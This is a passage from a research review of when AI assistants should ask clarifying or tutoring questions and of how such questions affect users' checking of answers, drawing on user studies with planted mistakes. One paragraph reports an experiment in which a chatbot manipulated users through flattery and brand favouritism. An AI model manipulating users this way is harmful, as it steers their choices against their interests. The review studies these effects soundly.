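The rule needs odds, which a user's request doesn't provide. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) proposed INTENT-SIM, a method for estimating how uncertain a request is. An assistant can be unsure of its answer because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because the request is ambiguous, and asking the user a question helps only with ambiguity. INTENT-SIM therefore bases its estimate on what the user might have meant, not on the model's confidence in its answer.

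It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It produces ten replies that a user might give.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The share of replies in each group serves as the probability of that meaning, and a formula turns these shares into one number, the entropy, which is higher when the meanings are more evenly balanced.

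In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, a user requests a translation of "There, on the trunk," and the model asks what type of trunk the user means. Six in ten of the simulated replies describe the luggage space of a car, and the rest describe a large storage box. The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97. An even split would give 1, and unanimous replies would give 0. In another example, which asks how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has, the replies split 80 to 20 between awards won and nominations, which gives about 0.72. If the assistant could ask about only one of the two, it would ask about the trunk, because the entropy is higher.

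INTENT-SIM did slightly better than the alternatives in four of six tests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at picking out requests where clarification would improve the answer. When GPT-3 answered factual questions, asking about the 30 percent of requests with the highest entropy gave 49 percent of the improvement from asking about all of them. In translation, asking about the same share gave only 24 percent, which is worse than choosing requests at random. GPT-3 and the other models in these tests are very old, and a newer model might simulate users better.

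Entropy also measures only part of what the rule requires. The French word *coffre* can mean the boot of a car or a storage chest, so one translation might serve both readings of the trunk sentence. The user's answer would then not affect the translation, but an assistant that followed entropy alone would still ask. It would also fail to ask when there was a one-in-ten chance of deleting someone's files. And a simulation can include only meanings that the model comes up with, so a user who means something unusual may get a confident wrong answer.

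### What the rule leaves out

Models can also be trained to learn when to ask. Zhang and colleagues had simulated users with different meanings in mind reply to each clarifying question. The training favored the question over a direct answer only if it led to more of these users getting the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer to discourage needless questions. This method scored four to five percentage points higher at matching users' expected answers than training on ratings of single replies.

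Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead by simulating several possible continuations of a conversation and rewarding the model for how well they turned out. The reward combined task success with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Their model asked more questions, and people who wrote documents with it were more satisfied and finished sooner.

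These calculations don't account for what the user can do afterwards. A pupil who copies a solution gets the same correct answer, with less reading, as one who solves the problem after ten minutes of hints. For their mathematics training task, Wu and colleagues measured success by the accuracy of the final solution. The user's rating at the end of a conversation, which Herlihy and colleagues suggest as a measure of value, also comes too early to show whether the user can solve a similar problem a week later.

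Leaving out the user's later ability changes what the rule recommends. If someone types a complete fraction problem, there is nothing to clarify, so a question can't improve the answer. If a question that gets the user to work out a step takes time and effort worth 4 units, the usual rule counts it as a loss of 4. When later ability is included, the question is worth asking only if the user's gain in ability is worth more than 4. It probably isn't for a carpenter who needs one measurement, but for a pupil with an exam on Friday, later ability may be nearly the whole point.

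The assistant can rarely tell from the problem which of them is typing. This is uncertainty about what the user wants, so the rule applies, and the assistant could ask, "Do you want the answer, or help working it out?" Some pupils will ask for the answer against their own interests. Still, the question leaves the decision with the user, and Papert's main complaint about the teletype was that it took such decisions away.

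### Four questions about one problem

Suppose the problem is

(5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10).

Twelfths work for the first bracket, which becomes 10/12 − 3/12 = 7/12. Tenths work for the second, which becomes 6/10 + 1/10 = 7/10. The product is 49/120, or about 0.41. An assistant that can do all this could still ask any of four things:

| Kind of question | Example | When | What the user works out |
|---|---|---|---|
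| Clarifying question | Do you want a fraction or a decimal? | Before the answer | Nothing about fractions |
| Tutoring question | Which common denominator could you use for 5/6 and 1/4? | Before or instead of the answer | One step |
| Commitment step | What answer do you get? | Before the answer | The whole problem |
| Checking question | Should the result be below 1? | After the answer | Whether the size makes sense |

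An assistant asks a clarifying question to get information it lacks from the user, and a tutoring question to help the user find information the assistant already has. The decision rule was made for clarifying questions. Zheng and colleagues also separate questions that elicit preferences from questions that prompt people to reason about an answer, and Sturgeon and colleagues scored asking for missing information and encouraging learning as two behaviours. GPT-5 was among the best at asking for missing information but scored only 43 percent for encouraging learning. In the learning tests, simulated users had explicitly asked for guidance without the answer, but the typical model explained the whole method and then stated the answer.

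If an assistant asks what form the answer should take, a user who says "fraction" gets 49/120 without doing any mathematics. That question doesn't help if the aim is for people to build a representation of the subject. A clarifying question can still help an assistant teach if it asks about the learner. For example, the assistant could ask "Have you used common denominators before?" and should then use the reply to decide whether to give a worked example or a hint.

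The wording of a tutoring question affects how much the user has to work out. The question in the table reveals the main idea, that sixths and quarters need a common denominator, so the user only has to find 12. If the assistant asks "Can you subtract quarters from sixths as they stand?", the user has to work out that idea too. A series of narrow questions, each settling one step, could lead someone to 49/120 without their ever deciding what to do next, as in Papert's "Mary had a little lamb" lesson.

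The commitment step leaves everything to the user, including the choice of method. It also reveals mistaken ideas. A pupil who thinks you subtract fractions by subtracting the tops and bottoms separately will turn the first bracket into 4/2, or 2, and the second into 4/15, and will answer 8/15. That answer reveals the mistake, much as the half-drawn hexagon showed what the child thought about corners, and the assistant can then respond to it. But a pupil in a hurry can just type any number, and a beginner with no method may only get stuck. Asking for the working as well as the answer makes an empty guess harder, though it takes more time.

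When an assistant asks a checking question, the method is already on the screen, and the user needs a sense of size to judge the result. Both brackets are less than 1, so their product must be smaller than either. Checking for this would expose an upside-down answer of 120/49, but the wrong answer 8/15 is also below 1 and would pass. The question "Can 5/6 minus 1/4 be 2?" would catch the mistake behind 8/15. People who can answer such questions can usefully think of fractions as quantities, even if they have forgotten how to find common denominators. A check that people can pass with a quick "yes" requires much less of them.

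The commitment step leaves most of the building to the user. How much a tutoring question leaves depends on its wording, and a checking question leaves a different and usually smaller part. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether users do that building, and whether it makes them more careful or more capable.

### Is saying what you want a kind of building?

A defender of clarifying questions could object that fractions are an unfair example. If an assistant's questions make people say exactly what they want, as programming does, perhaps those people are building something too.

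This is right for some kinds of work. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses the example of someone who asks for an image of a family having breakfast. The user may not yet have decided who is at the table, what they are eating or whether anyone is in a good mood, and questions about these details could help her imagine the scene. Questions could also help a child designing a game or a writer planning an essay, because deciding what to make is a large part of the work. Like a bug, a question such as "What happens when the ghost touches the player?" can show the child that her rules are incomplete.

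An assistant that asks first still chooses which gap to ask about. A child who writes a program has to discover that the ghost needs a rule, but the assistant's question tells her so and leaves her only to supply one. Many clarifying questions require even less of the user. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each question came with two options and a note on the advantages and drawbacks of both. Wu and colleagues give "Should I maintain an engaging tone in the conclusion like the introduction?" as an example of a good question, and a writer can answer it with one word.

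Training is likely to push questions further in this direction. *Asking What Matters* recommends, for good practical reasons, rewarding short conversations and questions that users can easily answer. An assistant trained this way will tend to drop the questions that would make people stop and think. A developer who wanted clarifying questions to help users construct their own understanding would sometimes have to favor a question that the user can't answer yet.

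The objection also applies only to the part of the work that the user specifies. Someone who describes a breakfast scene in detail may understand the scene better, but learns nothing about drawing it. In the fraction problem, the goal is complete from the start and only the method is left to learn. Describing the form of the answer more precisely won't show anyone why sixths and quarters have to become twelfths.

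## Do clarifying questions make users check answers more carefully?

Clarifying questions might make users check an answer more carefully, or less. Someone who has just decided, when asked, to fit a new lock herself has been thinking about the installation and may read that part of the answer closely. Or she may feel that the assistant has taken care of the installation, and skim it. Zheng and colleagues considered both possibilities before running the most direct test so far. When the assistant had asked clarifying questions, participants spent less time on its answer and were more willing to use it unchanged, whether or not it contained a mistake.

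### Six decisions with planted mistakes

The experiment had 180 participants recruited online, most of whom used AI at least once a week. Each worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, buying a smart lock, buying a car, finding an apartment, planning a night in New York, and arranging dinner for a group. Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

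Half the participants got an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each covering one part of the decision. The requirements appeared on the screen beside the answer, so anyone could find a mistake by comparing the two.

Zheng and colleagues assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models had written in advance, because a live model would have made different mistakes for different people. Four paragraphs covered installing the lock: a correct and a faulty version for people who wanted to fit it themselves, and the same for people who wanted a fitter. In the correct do-it-yourself paragraph, the lock would be installed within five days, but in the faulty version the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive.

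If the assistant had asked about a part, the paragraph followed the preference the participant stated, even when the paragraph contained a mistake. For example, a participant who had chosen to fit the lock herself got a plan to do so, but a week too late. If the assistant hadn't asked, the software picked a preference at random. A fixed schedule decided where the mistakes went, so both groups saw the same 18 mistakes equally often.

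Each participant received one correct answer and two answers with a single mistake each. In the question group, one mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't asked about. After reading an answer for at least 20 seconds, participants either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request, or chose to use the answer unchanged.

All the mistakes in the study were broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a false fact, so testing with false facts would have left little room to see whether questions made a difference. The results may not carry over to false facts, which are probably the mistakes that worry people most.

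### Readier to accept everything

People who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. In a model that accounted for differences between people and scenarios, their review time was 23 percent shorter. They also decided what to do with the answer about a quarter faster. They opened the sources for 37 percent of answers, compared with 46 percent for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

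The shorter reviews don't by themselves prove that people checked less. These times leave out the time spent on the questions, and someone who has already weighed up two ways of installing a lock can probably read about one of them faster. What people accepted is more informative:

| Answers accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with a mistake | 39% | 52% |

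The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, with no clear loss in their ability to tell them apart. Acceptance rose from 61 to 76 percent for correct answers and from 39 to 52 percent for wrong ones, and both increases are statistically significant. Two measures of how well people told the answers apart changed only slightly, and in opposite directions. The gap between the acceptance rates was a little wider with questions (24 points) than without (22 points), but people also accepted wrong answers 68 percent as often as correct ones with questions, compared with 64 percent without.

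Other features of an answer can have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when these came with explanations, and less on incorrect answers when these came with sources.

Some of the extra acceptance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment was reasonable, because the question group got answers that suited them better. Without questions, the software chose all three preferences at random. If people had a definite preference in every part, only one answer in eight would have matched all three, compared with one in two in the question group. Requests for a change of preference fell from 19 percent of answers without questions to 11 percent with them, as clarifying questions are meant to achieve. The comparison slightly overstates the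 benefit of asking, since a real assistant that didn't ask would guess the likelier preference instead of choosing at random.

This is also why Zheng and colleagues do not call acceptance over-reliance. A participant who rejected a faulty plan may have disliked the hotel without noticing that the plan was over budget. The 39 percent therefore understates how many people in the group without questions missed a mistake, and the gap between 39 and 52 percent may overstate how much the questions added to over-reliance.

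The question group also did worse on stricter measures, but the evidence is weaker. They named the planted mistake in their request for 30 percent of the faulty answers, compared with 38 percent in the other group. When the researchers explained each mistake at the end of the study, the question group said they had noticed 40 percent of them and the other group 50 percent. The question group also left the faulty paragraph unmarked 66 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent. Each of these differences could be due to chance, though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of eight or ten points.

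People left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 24 percent of the cases where they later said they had noticed the mistake. They left it unmarked in 90 percent of the cases where they said they had only suspected something, almost the same rate as when they had noticed nothing. Some of those suspicions may be hindsight, since people reported them after hearing what the mistake was.

Whether the extra acceptance does more harm than good depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two answers in three contained a mistake. Suppose instead that one in ten does, and that the acceptance rates stay the same. For every 100 answers, asking questions would lead people to accept 13.5 more correct answers unchanged (90 × 0.15) and 1.3 more wrong ones (10 × 0.13). The questions would then be worthwhile unless missing a mistake is more than about ten times as bad as revising a correct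 answer. Asking them therefore seems worthwhile when the answers are about earbuds, but doubtful when they are about medicines.

### Mistakes in the matters it had asked about

The averages hide a large difference within the question group. The table shows how people dealt with the faulty answers, depending on where the mistake was:

| Faulty answers | No questions | Questions, mistake in a part asked about | Questions, mistake in the other part |
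|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Faulty paragraph left unmarked | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Mistake named in request | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Mistake noticed, by later report | 50% | 37% | 43% |

Within the question group, the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in noticing is not. On those three measures, the question group did about as well as the group without questions when the mistake was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. Nearly all the extra missed mistakes were in parts it had asked about. This is the best evidence in the study that questions can make people less careful, because the same people handled both kinds of mistake after answering the same number of questions.

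This also makes the comparison of 24 points with 22 less reassuring. The gap between how often people accepted correct and faulty answers was only 16 points (76 − 60) when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 33 when it was in the part it hadn't. The overall figure of 24 gives these two cases equal weight, although the assistant asked about two parts out of three. If mistakes fell evenly across the parts, people would accept about 54 percent of the faulty answers and the gap would be 22 points, the same as without questions. An assistant that asked about every part might well reduce the gap below that.

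Participants in the experiment had their own preferences, but their requirements came from a made-up scenario. This may have made the requirements easier to forget once an answer gave participants what they had chosen. Papert thought people engage more with work that serves their own purposes, and someone buying a lock for her own front door would probably remember when she needs it. Participants also had nothing to lose by accepting a bad plan. The study is recent, and nobody seems to have repeated it yet.

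### A settled matter or a welcome answer

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. One draws on how people establish common ground in conversation. When someone asks a question, gets a reply and acts on it, both people can treat the matter as understood and move on. A user who says she will fit the lock herself, and then reads a plan in which she does, may feel that the installation is settled, even though the exchange never addressed the deadline. Zheng and colleagues call this feeling "perceived task resolution".

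The other explanation is that an answer that gives people what they wanted looks well considered, so they may not check it for faults. If so, it doesn't matter how the assistant found out what they wanted.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two causes always occurred together. Paragraphs on matters the assistant had asked about always followed the participant's choice, while the rest followed a random choice. Both explanations therefore predict that people will miss more mistakes in the matters the assistant asked about.

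To separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a fitting answer, a researcher could collect some people's preferences on a form several days earlier, then give them a fitting answer without asking anything. If they missed as many mistakes as people who had just been asked questions, the good fit would be enough to explain the effect. The researcher could also give everyone a recommendation that suits them all, but ask only some of them questions first. Any difference in how many mistakes the two groups missed would then come from the asking.

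For now, each explanation has some indirect support. People in the question group rated the assistant's understanding of their needs higher, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9. They also reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of and less need to double-check. The fit of particular paragraphs doesn't easily explain these ratings, because they concern the plans as a whole. General trust in the assistant was no higher in this group, so they seem to have thought that this task needed less checking, not that the assistant was more reliable. Zheng and colleagues suspect that good fit largely determined which paragraphs people accepted, while the sense that the matter was settled reduced their effort overall.

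Research on search engines also suggests that being asked a clarifying question affects users in itself. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a review, describes a study of voice search in which clarification improved people's experience even when it did not improve the system's performance. However, a better experience does not necessarily mean that people check answers less.

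The evidence on personalisation without clarifying questions is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, a survey-based profile for others, and neither for the rest. Afterwards, all participants considered AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. Participants whose chatbot received conversation summaries accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations), but this result was exploratory.

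After the first session, people in both personalised groups also reported taking less of the chatbot's advice than the others did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a machine that seems to know its user too early can feel intrusive. These results count against the idea that personalisation makes people believe whatever a chatbot tells them. They are weaker evidence about the lock, because thinking of uses for a household item had little to do with what people had told the chatbot about their relationships, and the task didn't require them to find a fault in something they had asked for.

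### Better letters and health conversations

Other studies report clear benefits from questions but measured different outcomes. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), people requested a short document such as a letter or an email. A language model asked them three questions and then wrote two versions, one using their replies and one using only the original request. Users saw both side by side, in random order. Across 71 documents, they preferred the version based on their replies 41 times and the other 25 times, and had no preference five times.

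This advantage may not last once people start revising. In 36 cases, users refined one or both versions with further instructions. They then preferred the version based on their replies by 18 to 13, which could easily be chance. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the model was told to include "creative original insights" only in the version that used the replies.

Tix and Binsted found little or no improvement in an earlier pilot of a similar system, reported in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*. Eight people requested 14 documents, and about half preferred the version written without their replies to the questions. Some questions asked for details such as the user's name, which people could fill in later. Tix therefore rewrote the prompts to produce more thought-provoking questions. In the larger study, 74 percent of users agreed that the questions had made them think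 about their request in new ways, and one said they would have been useful "even if I were still writing the letter myself".

That comment fits the earlier suggestion that, when deciding what to make is much of the work, saying what you want can be a kind of building. But it describes how people felt and doesn't show what they could do. Everyone in Tix's study answered the questions before seeing either version, so there was no group without questions to compare their thinking or checking against.

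In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google tested an assistant called the Wayfinding AI on people's own health questions. They began with interviews, and in the first round eight of the ten participants preferred a prototype that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately and then asked questions. In the next round, the prototype placed its questions in or after long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them. One participant thought they were "rhetorical questions".

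The final version of the Wayfinding AI always showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another, so people did not have to wait for an answer as they would with a strict clarification-first design. In the main experiment, 130 people used both this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. They found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals, and they found its questions more relevant. However, they showed no clear preference when asked which assistant they would rather use for a future topic. The two assistants also differed in layout, so the questions may not account for all of the benefit.

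Conversations with the Wayfinding AI averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary assistant. Its users spent many of their turns answering its questions, while users of the ordinary assistant more often asked it to expand on something it had told them. The longer conversations therefore show that people were willing to supply information, but not how closely they examined the answers.

Counting revisions has a similar weakness. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues had 12 people each use AI to build two user interfaces, one after answering a structured set of questions and one with an ordinary prompt. With the questions, people took longer over the first prompt but needed significantly fewer revisions, and some reported thinking harder about what they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues count the drop in revisions as a benefit, and perhaps it was. Zheng and colleagues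 also saw fewer requests for changes after questions, but some of the missing requests would have corrected a mistake. Researchers therefore need to know which answers were wrong before they can tell whether fewer revisions are a good sign.

Neither Tix nor Sayres and colleagues planted mistakes or tested whether people checked what they read. The health study also did not assess whether participants came away with accurate beliefs, although a well-tailored but wrong answer about health could do real harm. Neither these two studies nor the one by Zheng and colleagues tested people after taking the assistant away, so none of the three shows that clarifying questions make anyone better or worse at solving problems alone.

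### Getting people to look again

Clarifying questions are still useful because they produce answers that fit the user's needs, but it is hard to keep that benefit without giving people the impression that someone has already checked the result. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show which requirements it has verified and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" might strengthen the false impression.

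They also suggest asking another question after the answer, so that people look back at their requirements, but they did not test this. Having users commit to their own answer beforehand is a different remedy with its own evidence. How well a later question worked would depend on its wording. Someone who got the installation plan she chose could quickly say yes to "Are you happy with the installation plan?" To answer "On what date will the lock be on the door?", she would have to find the delivery time and work out the date, and a date two weeks away might remind her of the deadline.

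An assistant can't aim such a question at a mistake it doesn't know about. But it has a record of what it asked earlier, and its user is most likely to overlook mistakes on those topics. It could recheck those parts of its answer before showing it, and save its later question for the one where a mistake would do the most harm.

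## Does answering first oneself reduce acceptance of wrong AI answers?

There is some evidence that answering first makes people harder to mislead. If a pupil works out that an answer is 8/15 and an assistant then shows her 49/120, she knows at once that at least one of the answers is wrong. If she had seen the assistant's answer first, she would have had nothing to compare it with. But people who answer first still accept a lot of wrong advice, and designs that make them reject more wrong answers can also make them reject more right ones.

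Most of the evidence comes from studies of decisions made with AI advice. In each study, a person has to choose between options, a program recommends one, and the researchers count how often the person follows a bad recommendation.

### Fewer carbohydrates

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that people have to think about it. Doctors do this with checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried it with people receiving AI advice, because explaining the advice had not stopped people from following it when it was wrong. They suspected that people seldom think an explanation through and take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

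Their participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing one that was fairly low in it.

In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. There were three forcing designs:

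- **Commitment:** people chose a replacement alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- **Delay:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Request:** the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

The 199 participants did as follows at picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
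| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes but made no difference to their overall results, and they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. If 57 percent of all choices were correct, and 27 percent were correct on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, then about 67 percent were correct where the AI was right ((57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75). The same calculation gives 72 percent for the ordinary designs. These figures are rough and the gap may be due to chance, but it would explain why catching more mistakes brought no overall gain.

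The experiment also can't show that answering first in particular helped, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second wait may have worked as well as answering first, perhaps because people used the time to form their own opinion.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77 to 57 percent. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50 to 37 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

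Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. That is possible, but both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Oddly, only the people who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. On this account, accepting a suggestion normally saves that effort, and cognitive forcing works by making people do some of the thinking anyway. Effort also matters after the AI has answered. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took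 extra work.

### Judging before the AI does

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a more direct test, an experiment with 240 trainee teachers. A third of them judged each of 12 teaching scenarios before seeing an AI's recommendation, a third saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading, and the trainees who judged first were less susceptible to those.

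These trainees also had a neutral review stage, which the recommendation-first group did not. The result therefore applies to the whole procedure, and part of the benefit may have come from having to look again.

Committing to an answer could also make people stubborn. Someone who has just written down 8/15 may defend it against the AI's correct answer of 49/120. Rejecting advice more often is an improvement only if the additional advice rejected is wrong, so researchers need to distinguish better judgement from general distrust.

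### Better judgement or general distrust?

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of reliance. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Both measures count shifts towards the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong.

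Another common measure is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. It is closer to what matters, but can still mislead. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With the ordinary design, people accept 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. One new design just makes them suspicious, so that they reject a quarter of the answers they would have accepted, without regard to quality. Another helps them spot mistakes:

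| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 | 1.5 |
| General distrust | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 65 | 1.5 |
| Better judgement | 72 of 80 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 83 | 2.0 |

A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Both new designs reduce acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 45 percent, so they are equally successful by that measure. But the suspicious people make 15 fewer good decisions than before.

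The last column divides the acceptance rate for right answers by the rate for wrong ones. This ratio rises only for the design that improved people's judgement. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call it the appropriate reliance ratio. They calculate it only from cases where a person's own first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agreed had no decision to make.

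People who become stricter, accepting only the answers that look most convincing, will usually raise the ratio without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure d′, from signal detection theory, separates that ability from how readily people accept answers in general. Researchers should still report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, since neither the ratio nor d′ shows how much good advice a design leads people to reject.

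Bo and colleagues used their ratio in an experiment with 400 people. Each answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some got plain advice, and others got it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with an argument that left the final answer for them to work out. The results for the reasoning questions were:

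| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. People also accepted less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. Nothing significantly improved it on the bean jars, so the reminder's one success could also be due to chance.

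People given plain advice switched to wrong answers 56 percent of the time when the advice was wrong, even though they had all committed to an answer first. They often replaced one wrong answer with another, since only 36 percent of first answers to the reasoning questions were right. The bonus also rewarded both the first and final answers, which gave people a reason to hedge by changing theirs. Even so, committing to an answer isn't enough to stop people from accepting wrong advice when they have little confidence in that answer. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without that step.

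### Asking instead of telling

An assistant can also try to make people think by turning its explanation into a question. Suppose someone argues that a park is dangerous because a child was hurt there last week. Instead of explaining that one accident doesn't show that the park is dangerous, the assistant could ask, "Does one accident show that the park is dangerous?"

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. They were significantly better at recognising flawed statements when the AI asked questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. The questions were about the reasoning itself, unlike the clarifying questions that Zheng and colleagues tested.

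But the AI in Danry and colleagues' experiment was always correct, so its questions pointed people towards real flaws. The result shows that questions can convey good advice well. A mistaken assistant would ask about the wrong thing, and its leading questions might mislead people just as effectively. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with users.

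Two experiments from 2026 support that caution. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

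People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors. Those who answered the "what if" question missed the most, though users found that question more helpful. Neither question reduced missed errors significantly more than the "Proceed" button. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found lower odds of accurate feedback after the assumptions question than after no question. The experiment suggests that the wording of a checking question matters, but not that either of these questions is better than none.

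In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without protection, they followed 71.7 percent of its slanted recommendations. A warning that appeared during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other results.

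The extra writing may have distracted people from the conversation, or the difference may be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 people. The percentages cover only recommendations that people should have resisted, so the warning that worked could have done so by making people suspicious of everything the chatbot recommended.

### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually explain their answers without anyone asking, and this can work against the user's own judgement. Kim and colleagues gave their 308 participants eight difficult yes-or-no questions, with answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

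| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 1.08 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 1.04 |

Some of the ratios are below 1 because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations led people to accept both right and wrong answers more often. Sources alone led them to accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, which general distrust cannot explain.

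Like an answer of one's own, a source helps by giving people something to compare with the assistant's answer, but only if they look at it, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not click, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of an assistant's sources.

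Some explanations contradicted the wrong answers they were meant to support. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers with such contradictions 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier in other ways.

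Other experiments only partly agree about explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased over-reliance when tutors and other adults made tutoring decisions with an AI. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change over-reliance or under-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

### After the advice stops

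People may behave differently at work than in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and four that did not. All four tested people with relevant expertise on tasks like their own work. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in. Having people answer first may therefore help experts less, because they already have their own opinions.

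Nearly all these experiments also measured decisions only while the AI was present. Someone who rejects a bad suggestion about a meal may have learned something about carbohydrates, or may only have become wary of that AI. Distinguishing the two requires a later test without the AI, and the same is true when students attempt problems before getting AI help.

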